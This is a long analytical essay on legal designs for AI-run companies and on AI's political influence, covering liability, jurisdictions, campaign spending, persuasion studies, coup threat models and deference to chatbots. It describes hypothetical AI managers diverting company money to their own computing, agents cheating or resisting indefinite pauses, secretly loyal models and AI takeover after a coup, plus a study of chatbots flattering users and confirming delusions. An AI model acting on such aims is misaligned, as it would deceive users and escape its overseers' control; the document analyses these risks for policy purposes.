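The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's rules are written into software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its members vote with digital tokens. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that even a DAO needs a human representative to sign certain documents, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the DAO's obligations when it is formed. According to *Algocracia y DAO*, a legal analysis of the draft, only people who pass an identity check may acquire a share. The administrator is personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse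 of power or breaking the law.

Article 1 allows a company's bylaws to direct its profits to any purpose, which could help AI systems more than the idea of non-human shareholders. Founders could therefore try to require their company to spend everything it earns on computing for the agent that runs it. The human administrator would be following the bylaws by paying for the agent's servers. But the same article requires a company's activity to benefit its members directly or indirectly, so a court might refuse to enforce such a rule.

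The government promised to tighten the bill after critics objected. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on 20 August that a new version would require a responsible person or legal entity with the competence to control the automated systems, ruling out a company with no human involvement. But that legal entity could be another company, so depending on the final wording, the human could end up further from the decisions than under the original bill. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* reports that the draft would also let single-member companies own other single-member companies, so there could be several companies between an agent and the nearest human.

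Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that the bill was still in committee on 27 September. The academic proposal behind it, by the technology executive Emiliano Kargieman, included insurance, a human committee that would share liability, and an off switch. Pessarini's sources complained that the bill specified none of these.

### Delaware's trial and Próspera's registry

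Delaware is the legal home of more than 2 million companies. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan for an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) that an AI agent would manage from day to day. The company could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. It would have a single member, either a person or an organisation, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed to do so, or used the company to commit fraud or deliberately break the law.

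AICs would exist only within a supervised trial. A committee that includes Delaware's Attorney General and Chief Justice would decide which companies to admit. Each AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test company and that the state does not endorse it. Officials could suspend it or ask the state's business court to dissolve it. AICs could not be banks, and the trial would end after 30 months unless legislators extended or replaced it.

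Both authors are promoting the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the state's private partners, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Spotlight Delaware reported that legislators would not consider the bill until 2027, and that applicants could ask for an exemption from any Delaware regulation. When asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the bill's main drafter said he didn't think a company would do that. How well the public was protected would therefore depend heavily on which companies and exemptions the committee approved.

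The owners' protection is also uncertain. The law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would shield its owner from liability, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. In ordinary company law, limited liability protects owners from the company's debts but not from claims over their own wrongs. Someone who put an agent to work knowing that it made dangerous mistakes could be personally liable for negligence, whatever kind of company the agent ran.

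Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, says in *A jurisdiction for AI agents* that an agent can already register a company from start to finish through the zone's software. It offers agents "legal personality, not personhood", which it describes as standing to own entities and enter agreements. But Próspera checks who ultimately benefits from each company. If that must be a human, the agent is only filing forms for a client, but if it can be the agent itself, Próspera has gone further than Delaware or Argentina would. Other countries might not recognise the result, especially since Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional.

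### Companies that people own and AI systems run

Arbel and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that nobody may know which AI did something. In their example, a man asks Claude to speed up his home internet. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The systems blame one another, and some no longer exist. Suing the man would do little to prevent such accidents, because he could not have watched every system. Punishing a different AI would not deter the one responsible.

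Their answer is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People own it, and a public register lists their names. The owner gives an AI manager a private key, like the one that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. The manager can use it to spend the company's money, make contracts and settle lawsuits. It can also give other AI systems more limited keys, such as one that only allows spending up to $100. A seller can check any key against the register in less than a second. The law would treat everything signed with a valid key as the company's own act, even if an AI system had disobeyed the company's instructions.

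Arbel and colleagues expect this to sort AI systems into groups with shared goals. A manager could lose all the company's money by giving full powers to a system with different goals, so it would be careful about which systems it trusted. Companies with careless managers would go bankrupt. DAO laws in Wyoming and Tennessee already let software govern some legal entities, but Arbel and colleagues want more than an optional new type of company. They would eventually require AI agents to register before doing business with the public, and require businesses to check the registration.

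The table compares these designs with the proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems property rights for the sake of human safety.

| Design | Who owns it | Who manages it | Who pays for harm | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's automated company | One or more persons | AI, under a human administrator | The company, and people who do wrong themselves | Its members and the authorities |
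| Delaware's AIC | One person or organisation | An AI agent | The company, and its owner in cases of underfunding, fraud or deliberate lawbreaking | Officials and the business court |
| A-corp | People named in a public register | The AI with the main key | The company, and owners who are at fault | Its owners and the courts |
| AI property rights | Nobody owns the AI | The AI itself | The AI | Courts, by taking its money or its permission to trade |

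An AI would control an A-corp's assets from the first day. The owner could take the profits out or close the company, but until then the AI would decide how to spend the money. If it spent $200,000 on computing for its own purposes, the owner would probably have to bear the loss, because the seller would have confirmed that the key was valid and delivered the computing. The rule that makes it safe to trade with an A-corp also makes it harder for the owner to undo the AI's decisions.

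Some owners might let the AI have money. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner could pay a successful AI manager a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the company's assets on its own goals. Suppose an unpaid AI would make the company a profit of $80,000 a year, and one that could direct a tenth of the profit would make $100,000. By paying the AI, the owner would keep $90,000 instead of $80,000, and the AI would have $10,000 a year to spend on its own goals even though it owned nothing.

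Competition between A-corps would not necessarily favour loyal managers. If a manager persuades its owner to reinvest all the profit, its company will outgrow one that pays out half. The owner may be happy with this, but the manager ends up controlling far more money than the other company's manager does.

Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the money from automation may go to a few AI developers instead. Governments could tax A-corps, limit their size or keep them out of important industries. A public register would make these measures easier, as long as voters still wanted them and governments could enforce them.

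### Whether there would be anyone to punish

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times. He argued that legal personhood would give AI agents access to the financial, economic and political systems, with no human to hold accountable when things went wrong. The threat of prison may deter an executive, but it would not deter a machine. He warned that a country could become an "AI-state", in which non-human corporations governed the people. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari, saying that agents should have no more rights than a laptop.

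Milei replied that personhood would make these systems easier to govern, because the authorities could monitor a registered company, fine it, disable it, take its assets or dissolve it. Daily Maverick, which reported the exchange, found this part of his case persuasive, because if an agent with no legal identity empties someone's bank account, the victim has nobody to sue.

But a registered owner would solve that problem without making the AI a person, which is how the A-corp works. Milei's fines and seizures would also do little to a company with no money. Harari's objection is stronger against the non-human corporation Milei announced than against the bill, which requires a human administrator whom a court could send to prison.

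The administrator might know very little, though. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year and supervised 1,000 automated companies would have two hours a year for each. If one of the agents defrauded a customer, the administrator could truthfully say they knew nothing about it. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer whom Pessarini quotes, thinks it would be hard to hold a named human responsible, because courts would have to find malice or fault in an algorithm's decision. Delaware's exceptions for fraud and deliberate lawbreaking could raise the same difficulty, because the more an owner left to the agent, the harder it would be to prove that the owner meant to do wrong. A law could avoid this by making administrators liable for failing to supervise, even if they knew nothing about the harm.

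The risk of losing a good reputation might deter an AI from cheating, even if prison would not. Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) summarises this argument by the law professor Wulf Kaal. Suppose an agent's record will bring it business worth 100, and it could gain 30 by cheating, with an even chance of losing the record. Cheating would cost it 50 on average, so it would do better to stay honest. But if there were also an even chance that someone would wrongly erase the record anyway, cheating would cost it only 25 on average, and it would cheat. Kaal therefore thinks it matters who can stop an agent's record from being wrongly destroyed.

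He adds that an agent may accept a temporary pause if its record will still be there afterwards, but that an indefinite pause weakens or reverses the incentive to accept it. This could make Milei's threat to disable an AI less useful, since an agent that expected never to run again would have less reason to cooperate.

### Cheap companies and shared models

Limited liability encourages people to start businesses by capping what they can lose, but others bear any losses beyond the cap. Daily Maverick cites an example from the investor Dave Blundin, in which the owner of a 99.9% accurate AI financial adviser won't launch it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1%. At that rate, 1,000 of every million recommendations would be wrong. A liability shield might persuade the owner to launch the adviser, but clients would then bear more of the cost of its mistakes.

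Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI makes this problem much worse, according to a summary of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). His first point is that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business into many companies with very little money in each.

Suppose an owner has 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. If one company with $5 million runs them all, it can almost always pay for the harm, and accidents cost the owner about $1 million a year on average. A safety measure that costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk would save the owner about $500,000 a year, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the owner puts each agent in its own company with $50,000. The owner has invested the same total but can lose only $50,000 per accident. The safety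 measure now saves the owner only $25,000 a year, so the owner has no financial reason to buy it. Victims would receive a twentieth of their losses.

Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and minimum funding to discourage this. They note that large companies do not split into millions of subsidiaries. But that may be because subsidiaries need managers, accounts and paperwork, which AI agents could handle cheaply. Software registration like Próspera's would remove another obstacle. A minimum of $50,000 per company would not be a deterrent in the example above, since every company already has that much.

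Zucca also argues that many of these companies would run on the same model. Insurance works well when accidents happen independently, because most customers' premiums can pay for the few who have an accident that year. But a defect in a shared model could cause accidents at every company using it at once. If 1,000 companies with $100,000 each caused $1 million of harm apiece, they could pay only $100 million of the $1 billion total, and the victims would lose the other $900 million.

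Rules about how much capital companies must hold could miss this danger entirely. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. If the shared defect had a 1-in-300 chance of causing harm each year, it would be too rare to affect the requirement. Removing the defect would prevent an average of $3.3 million of harm a year, but would not reduce the capital anyone had to hold.

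The model's developer is in the best position to fix the defect, but Zucca says developers now bear only a small part of the harm their defects cause. He compares them to banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors. These banks must typically keep at least 5% of the risk. In the example, 5% of the $900 million in unpaid harm would be $45 million, but Zucca's argument implies that the developer should bear nearly all $900 million.

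He would therefore add up liability across all companies under common control, and make developers pay for their models' defects and hold capital for that purpose. Courts could use the A-corp's public register to find every company with the same owner, which would be much harder in states that let people form companies without naming the owners. The capital requirement would also affect who profits from AI, because developers would have to set aside some of their income to pay future victims.

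### What happens when the owner is gone

The designs would benefit different parties if the human owner died and nobody took an interest in the company. An A-corp would probably pass to the owner's heirs, who could collect its profits or close it. If they did neither, the AI manager would keep control of the money. An AIC would lose the person responsible for funding it, which would give officials a good reason to shut it down. Argentina's automated company would also pass to heirs, but they might receive nothing if its bylaws validly directed all the profits to the agent's servers.

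Of these designs, only giving an AI its own property rights would let it both legally own and control its money. In the others, people would be the legal owners, though an AI could still gain if its owner paid it a salary, wrote bylaws in its favour or stopped monitoring it.

The state laws against AI personhood would stop an AI from inheriting the company, but they would not make the heirs supervise it. Ohio's bill could do more for human control by keeping AI systems out of management jobs, but a human could still formally hold such a job and approve whatever the AI proposed.

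### Competition between jurisdictions

Governments have financial reasons to attract these companies. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, which is roughly $1,000 per company and about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote in April that a state should let people form companies using an AI agent and a digital currency, Delaware's governor replied "On it!" and linked to the trial.

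Argentina's government likewise told CNA that it wanted to attract automated companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that if the United States does not give these businesses a legal home, they will move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They may be right, but any government could use the same argument to justify having weaker rules than its neighbours.

A company can usually register in one state and operate in another. Arbel and colleagues cite an 1839 US Supreme Court case that let corporations from one state make contracts in another unless the second state's law forbade it. One permissive state could therefore register AI-run companies that do business across the country. Utah's ban on AI personhood might not keep out an AI-run company registered in Delaware, for example, because Utah would be recognising the company rather than the AI that runs it.

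Competition between countries would put the most pressure on the most expensive requirements for human involvement. If each company needed its own full-time human supervisor at $50,000 a year, an owner with 1,000 companies could save $50 million a year by moving somewhere without that rule. If one supervisor could serve all 1,000, the requirement would cost only $50 a year per company, and few owners would bother to move. Countries might therefore all keep requiring a human while competing to reduce what that human has to do.

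So far, however, political pressure has sometimes been stronger than competition. Argentina's government promised stricter rules after the criticism in the Senate, even though it was still trying to attract investors. It also refused to drop the identity checks for DAO members. A spokesperson said that DAOs wanting anonymity could keep operating outside the new law, but without its legal benefits. Weaker rules might not attract many companies anyway. The technology investor Lan Xuezhao told CNA that Argentina's bill alone was unlikely to make the country an AI hub, because that depended mostly on whether talented people moved there.

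Countries with large markets could also set their own conditions. For example, the United States could require any AI-run company that sells to Americans, wherever it is registered, to name a human owner and hold enough money to pay for the harm it might cause. Banks already have to check who their customers are, so they could refuse accounts to companies that did not comply. These conditions would be less effective against agents that use cryptocurrency and trade mainly with one another. Their owners would have little reason to pay for a human supervisor unless they needed a bank, a court or customers in a country that required one.

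## Who gains political influence

People can gain political influence by spending money they made from AI, or by using AI to persuade and govern others. AI systems may also influence people who ask them what to believe or do. Only this last influence could belong to the AI itself, and it would serve the AI only if the AI had aims of its own.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two rival groups spent heavily on AI policy in the US congressional elections of November 2026. Both worked through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, whose main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit published *AI Safety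 Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the source for this spending, while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future has the better record, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, about 38 will win even if its spending has no effect. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

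AI super PACs made their biggest general-election bet on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million to support her, but she lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered. The victory also lost Leading the Future a planned gift of another $25 million from Brockman, who dropped it because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

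*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and then mostly withdrew, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races. They had reason to be cautious, since two-thirds of voters in exit polls said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger about data centres had helped Democrats win control of Congress.

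Some individual donors spent more than either network. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, spent more than $445 million. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Some of that went to Leading the Future, so adding these sums together would count some money twice.

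The losses don't show that AI money is politically weak. The two networks spent about $117 million combined, roughly 0.6% of the value of one Anthropic founder's shares at the offer price, so donors could afford to spend far more next time. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop them, and a donor who wants no new rules needs fewer allies there than one who wants strict rules.

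Even successful donors can't be sure that the politicians they back will support their policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

Developers and their investors supplied much of the money on both sides, so a victory for Public First was also one for people with a stake in an AI company. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, said it would oppose industry-backed candidates. It spent more than $1 million against two of them, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

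None of the donors in these reports was an AI system. However, American companies are allowed to fund super PACs, so an AI that ran a company for a human owner might be able to make political donations if the owner didn't object.

### What developers got from lawmakers

Developers also lobby lawmakers directly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, a much older company with many other interests, spent about $24 million.

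In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The bill's author, Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to certain federal or European arrangements. Newsom signed the bill, which was much milder than the one he had vetoed. The industry failed to prevent regulation in California, but it got rules it could easily accept. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, after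 Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him.

The companies had more say over the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each of the six companies could reject any term it disliked by refusing to sign, whereas a legislature can impose a rule on a company that objects.

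### AI as a persuader

A campaign can also use AI to change voters' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

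AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
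| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably did better than the average AI.

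The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

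In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

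In a real campaign, the low cost of AI may matter more than its extra skill. Suppose a conversation just before an election changes the vote of 5 people in 100, and a campaign is 10,000 votes behind. Each person who switches sides narrows the gap by two, so the campaign must change 5,000 votes to draw level, which takes 100,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, that is about 23,000 hours, or £280,000 if canvassers earn £12 an hour. If an AI costs 10 pence per conversation, the same number of conversations costs £10,000.

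The campaign would still have to find 100,000 people willing to talk about politics for 14 minutes. At the roughly £12 an hour the researchers paid their participants, the voters' time would cost another £280,000 whether they talked to a person or an AI. Using AI would therefore save only about half the total. AI makes arguments very cheap to produce, but it doesn't make voters more willing to listen. It could have much more influence through chatbots that people already choose to consult.

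A campaign with a better AI than its rival gains an advantage. If both have the same AI, much of the effect may cancel out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could still gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. In all these cases, as in the experiments, the AI argues for a position that someone else chose.

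### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Persuasion matters most when a leader needs people's consent. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize and keep power without that consent. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, for example, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

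Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI can do the work of all but ten of them, that chance rises to 90%.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a few people might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model could pass that loyalty on when it helped build its successors. Or a developer's leaders could keep a far more capable model to themselves and use it to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons.

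To prevent this, the paper recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. Training AI to refuse could be very effective, because copies of one model will probably all obey or all refuse, whereas human soldiers each decide for themselves. If the developer had trained the model well, every copy would refuse. But whoever controlled its training could remove the refusal from every copy at once.

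The argument requires AI that can replace most of an army and a civil service, which does not exist yet. It also assumes that the AI stays loyal to the person who uses it. One commenter on an online post about the report doubted this, arguing that a person who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to control it. A coup could therefore make it easier for a system with its own aims to take over.

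### People who defer to AI

AI could also gain influence without anyone planning it, because people ask for its advice and follow it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used Claude itself to identify conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

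Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Milder problems were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

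Some users explicitly gave the AI authority over them. They called it "Master" or a guru, asked its permission for everyday decisions, and said it knew better than they did. Others sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written and later regretted it, typically making comments like "it wasn't me".

However, when users came away with false beliefs, it was most often because the AI had agreed with what they already thought. The AI mostly did not lead people towards ideas of its own. Users often sought this agreement, and they rated conversations with at least a moderate risk more highly than average. A developer that trains its models to win high ratings could therefore make the problem worse unintentionally. A flattering AI may help its developer keep customers, but it has little influence of its own if it tells each user what they want to hear.

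The study could not show what people did after most conversations, and it covered consumers rather than governments. There are a few public examples of politicians using AI. Sharma and colleagues note that British MPs appear to use it to draft speeches. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. The next month, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee public contracts, although the decree made Rama responsible for it.

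None of these cases shows an AI advancing its own aims. Showing that would require evidence that an AI repeatedly steered its user towards something the user had not asked for and that served the AI, such as more computing power or weaker limits on AI systems. This would be hard to spot if each politician saw only their own conversations. Auditors could look for it by asking the same model thousands of policy questions and checking whether its answers favoured such outcomes.

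An AI could change politics without having any aims. Suppose 10 million people ask the same model about a referendum, and a slight bias from its training changes the vote of 1% of them, moving 100,000 votes in the same direction. If they asked their friends instead, they would also get some biased advice, but much of the bias would cancel out.

In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that AI could change which ideas and customs spread. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Some harmful ones spread anyway, but customs that badly damaged the communities that followed them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems create, choose and pass on much of what people read and watch, ideas could spread because they suit AI systems, even if they harm people. They could also spread too fast for people to learn to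 resist them.

One small example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared its strange replies, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on text that included the stories. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and there is no sign that Sydney planned it. But it shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through human culture, even when developers would rather it didn't.

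### Why a government might stop needing its citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that ordinary people could lose influence because governments and companies would no longer need their work. The name refers to the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often treat their citizens badly. A government that depends on taxes from workers has reason to provide schools, roads and reliable courts, because these make workers more productive, while one that depends on oil can neglect its people and still be rich.

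Suppose a government spends 10 dollars on a person's education, which raises their lifetime wages by 50 dollars. If it taxes wages at 30%, it gets back 15 dollars, a profit of 5. If AI can do most jobs more cheaply, the same education might raise wages by only 10 dollars. The government would then get back 3 dollars and lose 7. It might still pay for schools because parents want them, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

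Drago and Laine expect governments in this position to rely on taxes on AI companies and businesses that use AI. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. A large rise in that share and a fall in taxes on wages would be an early sign that they are right.

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine worried less about inequality between people than about society having less reason to care about people in general, and about those already in power becoming harder to replace. An outsider without money can now build a political movement by persuading other people to work for it, but this may no longer be possible if labour has little value.

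Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have some power over governments even between elections, because governments depend on them as taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, a government could become less responsive to people, even if each agency automated only to save money. After some years, AI systems might draft the laws and run the agencies, and voters and ministers might not understand how these work well enough to change them.

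### Oil states that shared their wealth

Some countries have avoided the resource curse. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country is among the best in the world to live in. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

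Oman also shared some of its wealth, though it was not a democracy. Between 1995 and 2014, it earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, about as much as Equatorial Guinea. Each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers feared a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and spent money on ordinary people partly to keep them from joining it.

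There is also some doubt about whether the resource curse exists. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak government, civil war and slow growth. They doubt the political part, arguing that particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa produced what other scholars have mistaken for a worldwide pattern. If they are right, oil money by itself does not make governments ignore their citizens, and the comparison gives less reason to expect AI money to do so.

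These examples are only partly reassuring, because oil doesn't replace people the way AI might. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, but Norwegians still do the country's work, collect its taxes and serve in its army. Oman's rulers feared a revolt because they weren't sure they could stop one. A government that could use AI to watch everyone, and police the streets with machines that follow its orders, would have less to fear. Drago and Laine therefore do not expect the threat of revolt to protect people for long.

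### What the vote could still do

People who lost their jobs to AI could still vote, and voting has served pensioners well. Pensions and health care for the elderly take up about a third of US federal spending, and politicians who propose cuts risk losing their seats. But pensioners paid taxes during their working lives, and people who had never worked would have to rely more on their votes.

The midterms showed that voters can defeat candidates with rich AI backers. But these voters still earned most of the country's income, paid much of its tax and could go on strike. The election is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat people who could do none of these things.

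A vote also has power only if someone carries out the result. Suppose most voters elect a government that promises to tax the owners of AI and share the money. Officials must collect the tax, judges must enforce it against companies that refuse to pay, and the police must obey the judges. If people do these jobs, many will follow the law even when a powerful person tells them not to. If AI systems do them, the outcome depends on how those systems were trained and who can change their instructions.

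So voters might do better to protect these jobs early, while governments still depend on them. They could, for example, require human officers to approve any use of force, or let several institutions inspect the AI systems an agency uses. But the savings from replacing human officers would tempt a government, just as similar savings tempted the firms that dropped their human reviewers.
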